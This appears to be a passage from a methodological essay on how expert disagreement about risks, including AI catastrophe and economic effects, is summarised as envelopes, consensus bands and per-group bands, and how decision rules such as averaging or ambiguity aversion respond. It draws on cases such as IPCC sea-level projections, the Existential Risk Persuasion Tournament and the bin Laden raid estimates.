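A reader who saw only that band could infer that at least one participant gave each end value and that the rest fell between them, but not how sure anyone was. The highest and lowest forecasts differed by a factor of 650 million. Asking for intervals as well could have widened the band but not narrowed it, as long as each interval included the participant's own forecast.

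The band also doesn't show where the other 20 forecasts lie. All 11 skeptics were at 3% or below and all 11 concerned participants were at 4% or above, so the median of the whole panel would be 3.5%, a figure nobody gave. Much of the band's width came from the team's decision to recruit people with opposing views. A band from 22 randomly chosen AI researchers might have been much narrower, or even wider if a single respondent had answered 99%.

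## Consensus bands, which a panel agrees on

A research team can build an envelope without anyone on the panel agreeing to it. A consensus band does need some agreement, but people use the word "consensus" for at least four things:

- the overlap of the experts' ranges, which contains only values that every expert accepts
- the range that holds most of the experts' estimates
- a range that the experts settle on in discussion
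- a verdict that an institution issues in its own name

The team can calculate the overlap and the majority range from answers it already has, and the table shows both for the running example. A middle-half interval runs from an expert's 25th to 75th percentile, and the majority range covers the middle three of the five medians.

| | Overlap of 90% intervals | Overlap of middle-half intervals | Majority range |
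|---|---|---|---|
| Panel A | 0.004% to 2.5% | 0.02% to 0.5% | 0.1% only |
| Panel B | none | none | 0.02% to 0.5% |
| Panel C | 0.004% to 2.5% | 0.1% only | 0.02% to 0.5% |

In Panel C, each expert gives every rate a probability of at least 10%, so all five 90% intervals cover the whole range. But 0.1% is the only rate inside all five middle-half intervals. A reader who saw only that consensus band would think the panel was sure of 0.1%, although four of the five experts favour another rate.

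Disagreement narrows the overlap between experts' intervals. If the intervals are equally wide, the overlap is the width of one interval minus the distance between the lowest and highest estimates. Suppose the estimates are normally distributed and each interval is four times as wide as their standard deviation. A panel of five then typically has an overlap of about 1.7 standard deviations, while a panel of a hundred usually has none. A narrow overlap can therefore mean either that the experts are sure or that they barely agree.

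The majority range has a different weakness, which is that it can leave out an expert who accounts for most of the panel's average rate. In Panel B it drops one expert from each end. The expert at 2.5% accounts for 80% of the average and the expert at 0.004% for about a thousandth, so the average of the remaining three rates is 0.21%, a third of the original 0.625%.

### How panels reach a joint distribution

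Slides from a summer school at the University of Bristol (2013) distinguish three goals of structured expert judgement: a political compromise on a scientific issue, a census of scientists' views, and a rational consensus based on evidence. A Delphi study can serve as a census. Experts answer the same questions in two or more rounds and see or discuss the group's answers in between, but they don't have to agree. If the final answers still differ, the team combines them with a formula, and readers can see the disagreement only if the team also publishes the individual answers.

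Saeri and colleagues ran their survey as a Delphi study and published all of its data, so readers can examine more than the averages. They used language models to help summarise the experts' written comments. This could have left out an unusual argument, although the researchers reviewed the results.

The Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF), for which the University of Sheffield hosts software, aims at a single distribution for the whole group:

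1. Each expert writes down her own distribution before the discussion. She may give quartiles, or tertiles (which split her belief into thirds), or distribute chips over a row of bins.
2. A facilitator shows the group all the distributions and asks the experts to explain their differences.
3. The group agrees on the probabilities that a "rational impartial observer" would hold after hearing the discussion.
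4. The facilitator fits a curve to those probabilities and checks it with the group.

O'Hagan (2023), in *Expert knowledge elicitation with SHELF*, presents the observer as the basis for the group's judgements. This lets experts agree on a distribution without agreeing with each other. An observer who found all five experts in Panel B equally credible would assign a probability of one-fifth to each expert's rate. All five could endorse that distribution while staying certain of their own values, and the result would look exactly like Panel A's. Readers can still see the disagreement if the team publishes the individual distributions from the first step.

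The group also has to decide how convincing the observer would find each expert, and it may base that decision on one afternoon's conversation. If the observer gave the 2.5% expert half as much weight as each of the others, the average rate would fall from 0.625% to 0.42%.

The US seismic guidelines by Budnitz and colleagues grew out of the dispute between the two earthquake studies of the 1980s. Their most important conclusion was that procedural differences, more than technical ones, explained why hazard studies disagreed. The guidelines define four levels of study, which rise in complexity and cost, according to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission. For simpler issues, a "technical integrator" reviews the evidence, consults experts and builds the distribution. For the most contentious ones, a "technical facilitator/integrator" works with a panel:

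1. The experts study a common set of data and argue for the models they prefer.
2. They then stop acting as advocates and evaluate all the models, including those of their opponents.
3. The facilitator challenges their evaluations, and the experts revise them.
4. The facilitator combines the results into a distribution that should represent the views of informed specialists in general.

The experts only have to accept that the final distribution is a fair picture of what specialists think, even if they don't agree on a model. Dissent can shrink in the last step, because the guidelines permit the facilitator to give an outlier less weight, but the documentation should show whose views were given less weight and why. The National Research Council expected the full procedure to cost too much for anything except major critical facilities.

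### Whether discussion makes a panel more accurate

Discussion can correct plain mistakes. In the Delphi study for *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, one expert who was asked how much AI would raise a risk factor gave an estimate three times lower than the baseline without AI, apparently because the expert had overlooked the baseline. Another gave the same estimate for every level of AI ability. If a colleague had asked about either answer, the panel might have avoided an error that didn't reflect real disagreement. Discussion also lets experts share evidence that others on the panel may lack, and a regulator who has to set a single limit needs the panel to agree on one.

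The success of teamwork in the tournament that Satopää and colleagues analysed is decent evidence in favour of discussion, at least for short-term forecasts.

Comparing experts' accuracy before and after a discussion can mislead. In the earlier example, two people predict 1 and 3, the outcome is 4, and their average squared error is 5. If they meet and both adopt 2, their average squared error falls to 4, which looks like an improvement. But their average forecast was already 2 before the meeting, so the combined forecast is no more accurate. Discussion helps a panel only if it also improves the combined forecast.

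If experts conform, the combined forecast can get worse. Suppose Panel B's experts go through two more rounds without new evidence, and in each round they move halfway towards the median on a logarithmic scale.

| Panel B | Lowest estimate | Highest estimate | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.004% | 2.5% | 0.625% |
| After one more round | 0.02% | 0.5% | 0.18% |
| After two more rounds | 0.045% | 0.22% | 0.12% |

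The average has dropped by four-fifths, and the panel looks close to agreement. If each of the five original rates was equally likely to be true, the final band has a four-in-five chance of excluding the true rate. If the experts had spread their belief over each other's estimates, as conciliationists recommend, the average would have stayed at 0.625%. The harm arises because the experts compromised on a number instead of admitting more uncertainty.

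Experts may feel pressure to conform before a panel ever meets. Hansen (2007), a climate scientist, recalls how colleagues reacted to John Mercer's 1978 paper, which warned that global warming could destroy the West Antarctic ice sheet. Scientists who called the paper alarmist seemed to be considered more authoritative, and those who preached caution seemed to have more success getting research money. This is one person's impression, offered as a suspicion, but if he is right, a panel recruited from such a field would agree too readily on a low estimate.

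### Sea-level rise in the 2007 climate assessment

The West Antarctic ice sheet, which holds enough ice to raise the sea by about 5 metres, later became a test of consensus. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, projected in its fourth report that the sea would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century. The models behind this range covered the expansion of warming water, melting glaciers and the slow response of the ice sheets. They left out rapid changes in ice flow, which scientists had begun to observe but couldn't yet model.

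Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues (2007) argue in *The Limits of Consensus* that governments by then needed a full exploration of uncertainty more than they needed consensus. A search for consensus favours expected outcomes, and policymakers then anchor on the published numbers. In extracts reprinted in Grist's *Climate change the limits of consensus*, they point out that the IPCC's 2007 range for sea-level rise was narrower than its 2001 range and had a lower top, even though new observations had left scientists less sure about the ice sheets. The 2007 summary also omitted the 2001 summary's figure for West Antarctica's possible long-term contribution.

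The IPCC warned that faster ice flow could add 10 to 20 centimetres to the upper ends of the ranges if it increased in line with temperature, in a passage quoted on the website RealClimate (2007). It said that "larger values cannot be excluded", but that scientists understood too little to give a best estimate or an upper bound. According to the same passage, the 2001 ranges would have been similar if the IPCC had treated uncertainty in the same way, so at least part of the narrowing came from a change of method. However, the warning was in the text, separate from the table of numbers. The projections assumed that ice would keep flowing at the rates of 1993 to 2003, so leaving out a disputed contribution had much the same effect as predicting no acceleration.

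Not everyone accepts that consensus was to blame. A letter to *Science*, *A closer look at the IPCC report* (2008), calls several of Oppenheimer and colleagues' statements misleading, including the suggestion that a premature drive for consensus led the IPCC to understate the risk. Oppenheimer later co-wrote a more detailed study, *The rapid disintegration of projections* (O'Reilly, Oreskes and Oppenheimer, 2012), which drew on interviews with participants and the IPCC's documents. In the long extracts reproduced in Curry's *On the rapid disintegration of projections* (2012), O'Reilly and colleagues report that no interviewee mentioned pressure to reach a consensus. They conclude that new data were the main reason for dropping the projection, and that the way the IPCC had organised its chapters and writing teams made the uncertainty seem greater.

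That account weakens the charge of conformity, but the problem with the band remains. The experts published no number when they couldn't agree on one. Other writing teams in the same assessment avoided this problem. For climate sensitivity (how much the planet warms when carbon dioxide doubles), they showed the full spread of results with probabilities. Another working group gave a range for the ice sheets' long-term contribution and stated how confident it was.

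Oppenheimer and colleagues give the ozone layer as an earlier example. Most researchers had discounted certain chemical reactions, and nearly all models left them out. After scientists reported the ozone hole in 1985, those reactions turned out to explain it.

### How the International AI Safety Report words disagreement

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) summarises the research for governments with guidance from more than 100 experts. It gives an institutional judgement with some room for dissent. Under the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety principles and procedures*, the chair tries to bring the advisory panel to a consensus and makes the final decision if that fails. An accompanying page, the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), adds that the report should acknowledge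 where and why experts disagree and can note dissenting views.

Bengio and colleagues follow that instruction at first in their section on loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control. "Expert opinion on the likelihood of loss of control varies greatly," they write, and they trace the disagreement to different expectations about what AI systems will be able to do, how they will behave and where people will deploy them. Experts disagree about whether outcomes as severe as human extinction are plausible. Bengio and colleagues then conclude that loss of control "can therefore be understood as a risk with uncertain likelihood".

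The passage moves from Panel B to Panel A at the word "therefore". If some experts are confident that a catastrophe is implausible and others are confident that it isn't, "uncertain" describes a reader who gives both sides some credence, not the experts on either side. That is a reasonable position for a policymaker, but it is an inference about how to weigh the experts, and the passage gives no numbers to check it against.

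The same ambiguity affects the report's four scenarios for AI progress by 2030, which range from a standstill to systems that match or surpass humans at cognitive tasks. Bengio and colleagues describe all four as plausible and attach no probabilities. Every expert may find all four plausible, or each scenario may have its own supporters who dismiss the rest. Their wording on jobs is clearer because it separates two positions. Some economists expect new jobs to make up for the losses, while others expect automation to reduce employment and wages.

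A vote would show how many panel members dissented. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposes that a United Nations panel on AI aim for consensus but approve its report by a two-thirds majority if necessary, with notes of dissent. Under that rule, four members of Panel B could adopt "below 1% a year" over the fifth member's objection. Her note would be the only sign that the conclusion left out four-fifths of the average rate.

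### A Delphi study without forced agreement

*Toward Quantitative Modeling*, a paper led by the organisation SaferAI, keeps more of the disagreement in its cyber risk models. The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. They worked on one of the paper's nine models, which covers ransomware attacks on small businesses. For each risk factor and level of AI ability, each expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and a probability that the truth lay between them. Superforecasters then led an online discussion, and the experts answered again.

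The team combined the experts' answers by simulation instead of asking them for a joint answer. In each of many runs, a computer picked one expert at random, drew a value for every risk factor from that expert's distributions and calculated the yearly damage. No run mixed answers from different experts, so the result is a linear pool, which is a weighted average of the experts' damage distributions.

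The mean of the pooled damage estimates lay above the middle half of the distribution. The same is true in the running example, where the mean is 0.625% and the middle half ends at 0.5%. A consensus band around the middle would have excluded the expected damage. We can't tell from the pool alone whether the mean was raised by one alarmed expert or by a suspicion all nine shared.

The correlation between the width of an expert's ranges and that expert's distance from the group's mean varied from 0.08 to 0.8, with an average of 0.38. Some experts were apparently about as confident when their estimates were far from the group's mean as when they were close to it.

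For the other eight models, the team replaced the experts with five simulated ones by prompting the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 with different professional backgrounds. On the ransomware model, where the team could compare the two groups, the simulated experts agreed with each other more than the humans did and gave much lower estimates of total risk. In early experiments, a second round of estimates didn't improve their quality, though the team says it does in most human Delphi studies. The simulated experts' agreement may be genuine, but the team suspects they were too alike, so their estimates may not show where human experts would disagree.

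### Verdicts of a few words

AI developers issue verdicts too, often in a system card, the document that accompanies a new model and describes its tests and risks. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they couldn't rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. That verdict is like the top of an envelope, because one unconvinced assessor may be enough to justify it. Readers can't learn from it how many assessors were unconvinced or how worried they were.

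A rating such as "low" works more like a majority range. Suppose "low" means a probability of less than 1% a year. Everyone in Panel A would choose "low", since each estimates 0.625%. In Panels B and C, four experts would choose it and the fifth would object. If the developer follows the majority, the card will be the same for all three panels.

A change in the rating can be as hard to interpret as the rating itself. Suppose "very low" means the assessors' average is below 0.2%, and "low" means it is between 0.2% and 1%. Without the expert whose estimate is 2.5%, Panel B has an average of 0.16%, so the rating on the first card is "very low". If she joins before the next model comes out, the average rises to 0.625% and the rating on the second card is "low". Readers would probably conclude that the new model was more dangerous, even though only the panel had changed.

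## Per-group bands, one for each camp or profession

To make per-group bands, a research team sorts its experts into groups, summarises each group's answers as a range and prints the ranges side by side. Readers can then see whether, for example, economists and AI engineers expect different things, a difference that an envelope or a consensus band would hide. But the differences readers see depend heavily on how the team sorted the experts.

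The team could sort Panel B by opinion, into a low pair, a high pair and the middle expert on her own. It could also sort by profession if, for example, the experts at 0.004%, 0.1% and 2.5% were computer scientists and the other two were security analysts.

| Grouping | Group | Band | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| By opinion | Low pair | 0.004% to 0.02% | 0.009% |
| | Middle expert | 0.1% | 0.1% |
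| | High pair | 0.5% to 2.5% | 1.1% |
| By profession | Computer scientists | 0.004% to 2.5% | 0.1% |
| | Security analysts | 0.02% to 0.5% | 0.1% |

The five experts' estimates have no natural break, since each is five times the next lowest. Grouping the experts by opinion still makes them look like two camps that agree internally and are a factor of 125 apart, with one expert in the middle. Grouping them by profession shows no gap between groups, although the computer scientists differ among themselves by a factor of 625. On the logarithmic scale, differences between groups make up 90% of the panel's variance under the first grouping and none of it under the second.

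Sorting experts by opinion produces a gap between the groups whenever the experts don't all agree, even if the population has no distinct camps. If opinions follow a normal distribution and the team splits the experts at the median, the medians of the two halves will be about 1.35 standard deviations apart. With a standard deviation of half an order of magnitude, those medians differ by a factor of nearly five. Rosenberg and colleagues sorted by opinion on purpose because they wanted to study people who disagreed.

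Any split of Panel A into two groups gives both the same band. That band runs from 0.02% to 0.5% if the team uses 60% credible intervals, and is a single point at 0.1% if it uses only best guesses.

The choice of summary matters most for Panel C. Bands of best guesses make its low and high pairs look exactly like Panel B's. If the team instead averages the beliefs within each pair and prints the middle half, the bands are 0.004% to 0.1% and 0.1% to 2.5%, which meet at 0.1%. With 90% intervals, both bands cover the whole range.

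### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The best-known per-group figures on AI extinction come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. According to the institute's *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, 169 superforecasters and experts took part. They went through four stages of forecasting and discussion. Nobody can yet grade a forecast for 2100, so the institute experimented with bonuses for writing persuasive arguments and for predicting what other participants would say.

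Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* explains that "extinction" meant a world population below 5,000. A "catastrophe" meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. The table gives the medians for 2100. The nuclear figures come from a reader's comment below the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*.

| Median probability by 2100 | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Ratio | Gap in percentage points |
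|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% | 7.9 | 2.6 |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.55% | 7.4 | 0.5 |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% | 6 | 5 |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% | 2.2 | 11 |

The institute reports that the groups' estimates differed most on AI in percentage points. But the ratio between their estimates of extinction from nuclear war was almost as large as the ratio for AI. Participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear and biological risks. Part of the gap on AI may therefore reflect a general tendency to expect disaster rather than knowledge about AI.

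The two groups also differed in more than profession. According to passages quoted from the tournament report, about 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement that takes extinction risks unusually seriously. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Grouping people by profession can therefore partly group them by outlook.

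The medians don't show how much the members of each group disagreed. For AI-caused extinction by 2030, the superforecasters' median was 0.0001%, but their first-stage answers ranged from zero to 21.9%. Anyone who gives 21.9% for 2030 must give at least that much for 2100, and 21.9% is about seven times the experts' median for 2100. At least two domain experts put the risk by 2100 below 1%, since Rosenberg and colleagues later recruited them as skeptics. The two groups' full ranges for 2100 must therefore overlap, even though their medians were 0.38% and 3%.

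A different set of skilled forecasters might also have given a very different band. One reader of the institute's summary points to Samotsvety, a forecasting team with a strong record, whose 13 participating members put the probability of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25%. The tournament's superforecasters gave 2.13% for an AI-caused catastrophe. The numbers aren't strictly comparable, because the questions differ and Samotsvety's figure is conditional on no catastrophe happening before such AI exists. Still, the wording seems unlikely to explain a tenfold difference.

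Sampling intervals add to the confusion. For extinction from any cause, the upper end of the 95% interval around the median was only about two to five times the lower end, depending on the group. When a reader of the announcement remarked that the intervals for "the total extinction risk" seemed quite narrow, another replied that they concern each group's median forecast and leave out each forecaster's uncertainty. Round answers can narrow such intervals further. If enough participants answer exactly 1%, extreme answers from the others hardly move the interval around the median.

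The wording of the question may matter more than the choice of group. Another commenter notes that when the institute asked members of the public for odds ("1 in so many") instead of percentages, their estimates of extinction risk were about six orders of magnitude lower. An institute employee said the size of the effect had surprised the team, but guessed that it would be weaker among experts, who had already thought about the subject, and superforecasters, who are used to probabilities. Nobody had tested that guess at the time. If the format affects the two groups differently, it could explain some of the eightfold gap on AI.

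The gap remained after four months of discussion. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, find this puzzling if participants were weighing evidence by Bayes' rule, but less so if they were looking to confirm what they already believed. In support, they report that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, where events could soon prove them wrong. The pattern also has a more charitable reading, since someone can consistently expect a few ordinary years followed by a disaster.

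### What the near-term accuracy check can settle

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's short-term questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and domain experts did about equally well overall, and that both clearly beat educated members of the public. Both groups expected too much progress in climate technology and too little in AI. The superforecasters underestimated AI more, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk tournament*. Language models scored well above the forecasts on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, benchmarks of mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension.

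The overall tie gives no reason to prefer either group's estimate for 2100. The results on AI favour the experts slightly, since fast progress means the systems that worry them would arrive sooner. But predicting benchmark scores is very different from predicting extinction, and someone who correctly predicts the speed of progress can still misjudge its dangers.

The superforecasters' own answers roughly indicate how much the speed of progress should affect their estimates. When asked to suppose that AI able to replace human labour or transform the economy arrives by 2070, they more than quadrupled their estimate of extinction by 2100, from 0.38% to at least 1.5%. That is still only half of the experts' unconditional 3%, so a superforecaster who became sure that such AI would arrive by 2070 needn't adopt the experts' figure.

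Even a clearer result would not have changed an outside reader's estimate much. A reader who trusts both groups equally and averages their medians gets 1.7%. If the check had led her to give the experts twice as much weight as the superforecasters, she would get 2.1%. The short-term questions were a poor test anyway, because the participants most and least worried about AI had largely agreed on them.

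### Five groups on the economic effects of AI

The tournament's conditional question separates the pace of AI progress from its consequences, and the 2026 survey of the US economy by Karger and colleagues does so systematically. They contacted 4,866 experts, of whom 147 completed the survey, and kept 69 economists, 27 AI industry professionals and 25 AI policy professionals. 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public also took part. Most results merge the industry and policy groups as "AI experts".

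Everyone assigned probabilities to three scenarios for what AI systems will be able to do by the end of 2030:

- Slow: AI can handle half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day.
- Moderate: it can handle almost all of those that take five days.
- Rapid: it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks.

The economists gave these scenarios average probabilities of 38.6%, 47.4% and 14.0%. Respondents then forecast economic growth and other outcomes, overall and for each scenario. The table gives their forecasts of yearly growth from 2045 to 2049 if progress is rapid.

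| Group | Median best guess | Middle half of best guesses | Typical person's 80% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 3.5% | 3.0% to 4.5% | 1.0% to 7.0% |
| AI experts | 5.3% | 3.1% to 10.0% | 2.3% to 9.3% |
| Superforecasters | 4.0% | 2.6% to 5.0% | 1.0% to 7.0% |
| Public | 4.5% | 3.1% to 7.0% | 2.5% to 7.1% |

(The typical range runs from the median of a group's 10th percentiles to the median of its 90th percentiles. It covers 80% of a person's belief and the column before it covers half of a group's answers, so their widths aren't directly comparable.)

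The group medians are at most 1.8 points apart, while the middle half of the AI experts' forecasts spans almost 7 points. For the share of adults in the labour force in 2050, again after rapid progress, the medians of the economists, AI experts and superforecasters all lie between 54% and 55%, but the middle half of the superforecasters' forecasts runs from 35.9% to 60%. A report that printed only medians by profession would hide the disagreement within each profession.

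Karger and colleagues conclude that differences between groups are small compared with disagreement within them, and their standard deviations are consistent with this. If economists and AI experts held very different views of growth around 2050, merging the two groups would give a wider distribution than either has alone. The standard deviation of the overall forecasts is 2.17 points for economists, 2.29 for AI experts and 2.24 for the merged group. By the law of total variance, the difference between the two professions accounts for at most about 7% of the merged variance.

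Two samples from one profession can differ as much as two professions do. The median economist in this survey gave the rapid scenario 10%, and the median member of the public 19%. In the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which asked the same question in February 2026, the median economist gave it 20%. Some of that difference may come from timing, since this survey began in October 2025, but knowing that respondents are economists does little to predict their median answer.

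### Pace of progress or effects of progress

Karger and colleagues found that experts disagree mainly about the effects of capable AI, not about the pace of progress. For the economists, the variance divides as follows:

| Economists' forecasts | Own uncertainty about effects | Disagreement about effects | Own uncertainty about pace | Disagreement about pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth, 2030 | 78.7% | 16.1% | 4.9% | 0.3% |
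| Growth, 2050 | 75.3% | 19.4% | 5.0% | 0.3% |
| Labour force share, 2030 | 85.2% | 11.6% | 3.0% | 0.2% |
| Labour force share, 2050 | 56.7% | 39.7% | 3.5% | 0.2% |
| Wealth of the richest 10%, 2050 | 79.0% | 19.0% | 1.8% | 0.1% |

In every row, the economists' own uncertainty makes up more than half of the total variance, and disagreement about pace never makes up more than 0.3%. The AI experts' forecast of the labour force in 2050 is the main exception to the first pattern, but even there disagreement about pace makes up only 0.7%. The economist Tom Cunningham, by contrast, had argued in 2025 that people who disagree about AI and growth mostly disagree about the AI.

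The economists disagree about the pace of progress, but this explains little of their disagreement about growth. A quarter of them gave the rapid scenario a probability of 6.7% or less, and a quarter gave it 20% or more. Rapid progress would raise their growth forecasts for 2030 by only about one percentage point, so two economists who differ by 13 points on its probability would differ by only about 0.13 points on growth for that reason.

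The finding might not hold for a panel with more extreme members. For someone who expected rapid AI to bring growth of 30% a year, the same 13-point change in probability would move her growth forecast by nearly 4 points. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that their sample may leave out the most extreme views in the AI industry.

Their method also counts some disagreement about pace as disagreement about effects. The calculation merges the slow and moderate scenarios, so two economists who disagree about which of those is more likely seem to disagree about effects. This can't explain much of the result for 2030, since the median growth forecasts for the two scenarios are only 0.6 points apart. A larger worry is that respondents may have interpreted "rapid" differently, with some picturing brilliant software but clumsy robots, for example. Based on the written explanations, the researchers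 think most respondents interpreted it similarly.

Comparisons between groups are less reliable than comparisons among economists, because the researchers had to drop respondents whose answers were mathematically inconsistent. This removed 42% of the public's forecasts for the labour force in 2050, but only 5% of the superforecasters'.

### When groups are informative

Per-group bands are worth printing when the members of a group share evidence or a model that the others lack. Suppose the two Panel B experts with the highest rates have read confidential incident reports and the other three haven't. The bands are then 0.5% to 2.5% for those who have read the reports and 0.004% to 0.1% for those who haven't. Labeling the bands by who has read the reports helps a reader see what to ask for next. Sorting the experts by opinion could produce the same two bands, but the labels "alarmed" and "relaxed"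 would only repeat the numbers.

One can test whether a shared belief works as a model by sorting people on that belief and comparing their answers to another question, where the sorting doesn't guarantee a gap. Karger and colleagues split the economists by whether they gave the rapid scenario an above-median probability. Those who did expected slightly more growth, but the two halves' forecasts overlapped heavily, so separate growth bands for optimists and pessimists about AI progress would give a reader little information.

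When groups have different evidence, averaging all the experts' forecasts can lose some of it. In the earlier example, where the outcome is the sum of X₁, X₂ and U, suppose nine experts know only X₁ and one knows only X₂. Their average forecast is 0.9X₁ + 0.1X₂, and its error variance is 0.01 + 0.81 + 1 = 1.82. A reader who sees the two groups' forecasts separately, and knows that they rest on different evidence, can add them and reduce the error variance to 1. If all ten experts knew only X₁, splitting them by profession would produce two identical forecasts, and adding them would count the same evidence twice.

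## Why a decision maker might act differently on each

Suppose a decision maker can buy a safeguard that removes the risk of a severe AI incident for a year. Its cost is given as a share of the loss an incident would cause, so if the loss is $1 trillion, a safeguard at 0.3% costs $3 billion. She has consulted five experts and trusts them equally.

A simple argument implies that it makes no difference whether she consulted Panel A or Panel B:

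1. Her choice depends only on the cost of the safeguard, the size of the loss and her probability of an incident.
2. Because she trusts the experts equally, her probability should be the average of theirs.
3. That average is 0.625% for both panels.
4. Her expected loss without the safeguard is therefore 0.625% of the full loss in either case, and she should buy the safeguard if it costs less than that.

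At a cost of 0.3%, she should buy it whichever panel she asked. At 0.9%, she should refuse it.

The argument also works for longer periods, as long as she averages the experts' probabilities for the whole period her decision covers. Each Panel A expert puts the probability of at least one incident in the next century at 29%. Panel B's answers range from 0.4% to 92%, and their average is also 29%.

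Friedman and Zeckhauser (2014), in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability*, defend this view with two urns of 100 marbles, one containing 40 red marbles and the other 80. A player wins by drawing a red marble but can't tell the urns apart, so her chance of winning is 60%. If she acted as though it were lower, she would be giving the worse urn more weight than she thinks it deserves. They conclude that "between 40% and 80%" and "60%" are equivalent for someone choosing what to do now, unless some part of the range is more plausible than the rest.

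### The estimates before the bin Laden raid

In spring 2011, US officials debated whether Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. At a meeting in March, President Obama heard widely different probabilities. Drawing on published accounts, Friedman and Zeckhauser report that the leader of the CIA team pursuing bin Laden put the probability at 95%, the agency's deputy director, Michael Morell, put it at 60%, most of the others said about 80%, and a few said 40% or even 30%. Obama complained that the discussion offered "not more certainty but more confusion". Friedman and Zeckhauser read him as concluding that the odds were about 50/50.

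If estimates of 40%, 60%, 80% and 95% are equally credible, averaging them gives 69%. To get 50%, Obama would have had to give the lowest estimate about three-quarters of the weight and divide the rest equally among the other three.

The figures probably weren't equally credible. The lowest came from a "Red Team" whose job was to challenge the evidence, and the highest came from someone who may have been too invested in the hunt. The average without those two is 70%, close to the average with them. Morell said everyone was looking at the same intelligence and the differences came from past experience. He himself remembered the mistaken assessments of Iraq's weapons.

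John Kay's *The Point Of Probabilities* rejects the claim that Obama settled on a probability of 50%. It argues that Obama made his decision without knowing whether bin Laden was in the compound, and that his later remark that the probabilities "disguised uncertainty" was a complaint about assigning probabilities at all.

Friedman and Zeckhauser recommend that analysts combine their estimates before they brief a president, because they can judge one another's credibility better than he can. That would probably have reduced the confusion. But Obama would then have had to accept the analysts' weighting of the estimates, and he might not have learned that the highest came from the head of the hunt for bin Laden and the lowest from a team assigned to challenge the evidence.

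### When the average is the wrong probability

Step 2 of the argument can fail when the experts know different things. Friedman and Zeckhauser give the example of two analysts who both start from a 5% probability that a country will attack its neighbor this year. One learns that the country is secretly importing arms and raises her estimate to 30%. The other learns of unannounced air force exercises and raises his to 40%. The average is 35%, but someone who knew both facts would presumably estimate more than 40%.

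The combined probability of an attack depends on how the two discoveries are related. Suppose they are independent of each other, both when an attack is coming and when one isn't. The first discovery multiplies the odds of an attack by about 8, and the second by about 13. Together they raise the odds from 1:19 to about 5.4:1, a probability of 84%.

Two analysts can arrive at the same number from different evidence, so agreement doesn't rule out unshared evidence. But disagreement is a reason to check for it. If the Panel B expert whose estimate is 2.5% has read confidential reports that the others haven't, the decision maker should ask what is in them before averaging the estimates.

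Overconfidence is another reason to depart from the average, and it affects the panels differently. At least four of Panel B's five experts must be wrong, so a decision maker might suspect that all five are. Suppose she gives a 5% probability to a rate of 12.5%, one step above the panel's highest, and 5% to a rate of 0.0008%, one step below its lowest, and splits the other 90% evenly among the panel's five rates. Her probability of an incident next year is then 1.19%, almost twice the panel's average, and she should buy the safeguard even at 0.9%.

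She has widened the range equally in both directions on the logarithmic scale, but the added high rate raises the mean far more than the added low rate lowers it. Panel A's answers don't prove overconfidence in this way. Its experts may still be overconfident, as the ice-sheet experts were, so she might widen their range too, though with less reason. Someone who cares only about expected loss can accept this, because it changes her probability but not her decision rule.

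### Decision rules that penalise disagreement

Many people would rather bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 black marbles than on one whose mix they don't know. Economists call this ambiguity aversion. *A Smooth Model of Decision Making Under Ambiguity* (Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji, 2002) gives as its first real-life example a manager who asks several experts for the probability that a venture will succeed and gets different answers.

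In the model, stated here in terms of losses, the decision maker first calculates an option's expected loss Lᵢ according to each expert i. She then applies a function φ to each Lᵢ and averages the results, weighting each expert by how credible she thinks they are. If φ is a straight line, she ranks options by ordinary expected loss. If φ curves upwards, high expected losses count disproportionately, so she dislikes options on which the experts' figures are far apart.

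Squaring is a simple choice of φ. The safeguard costs the same whichever expert is right, so the most she should pay for it is the square root of the average of the squares:

√[(L₁² + L₂² + L₃² + L₄² + L₅²) / 5]

The squares of Panel B's five rates (in percent) average 1.302, and the square root of that average is 1.14%. Panel A's five expected losses are all 0.625%, so its result is 0.625%. If the safeguard costs 0.9%, she therefore buys it after consulting Panel B but not after consulting Panel A, although both panels have the same average.

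A more extreme rule considers only the expert with the highest expected loss. Klibanoff and colleagues show that this worst-case rule is the limit of their model as ambiguity aversion grows without bound. If the tenth power replaces the square, the safeguard is worth 2.13% for Panel B, and the figure approaches 2.5% as the power increases.

| The most the safeguard is worth | Average of experts | Squares | Worst expert |
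|---|---|---|---|
| Panel A | 0.625% | 0.625% | 0.625% |
| Panel B | 0.625% | 1.14% | 2.5% |
| Panel C | 0.625% | 0.79% | 1.56% |

The gap between the panels depends on where she applies the rule. The table shows the result of applying it across experts. She could instead apply it across the five candidate rates, which each Panel A expert considers equally likely. The safeguard would then be worth 1.14% for Panel A as well. If Panel A's experts withdraw their weights and give only the unweighted set "0.004% to 2.5%", the worst-case rule gives 2.5% for both panels.

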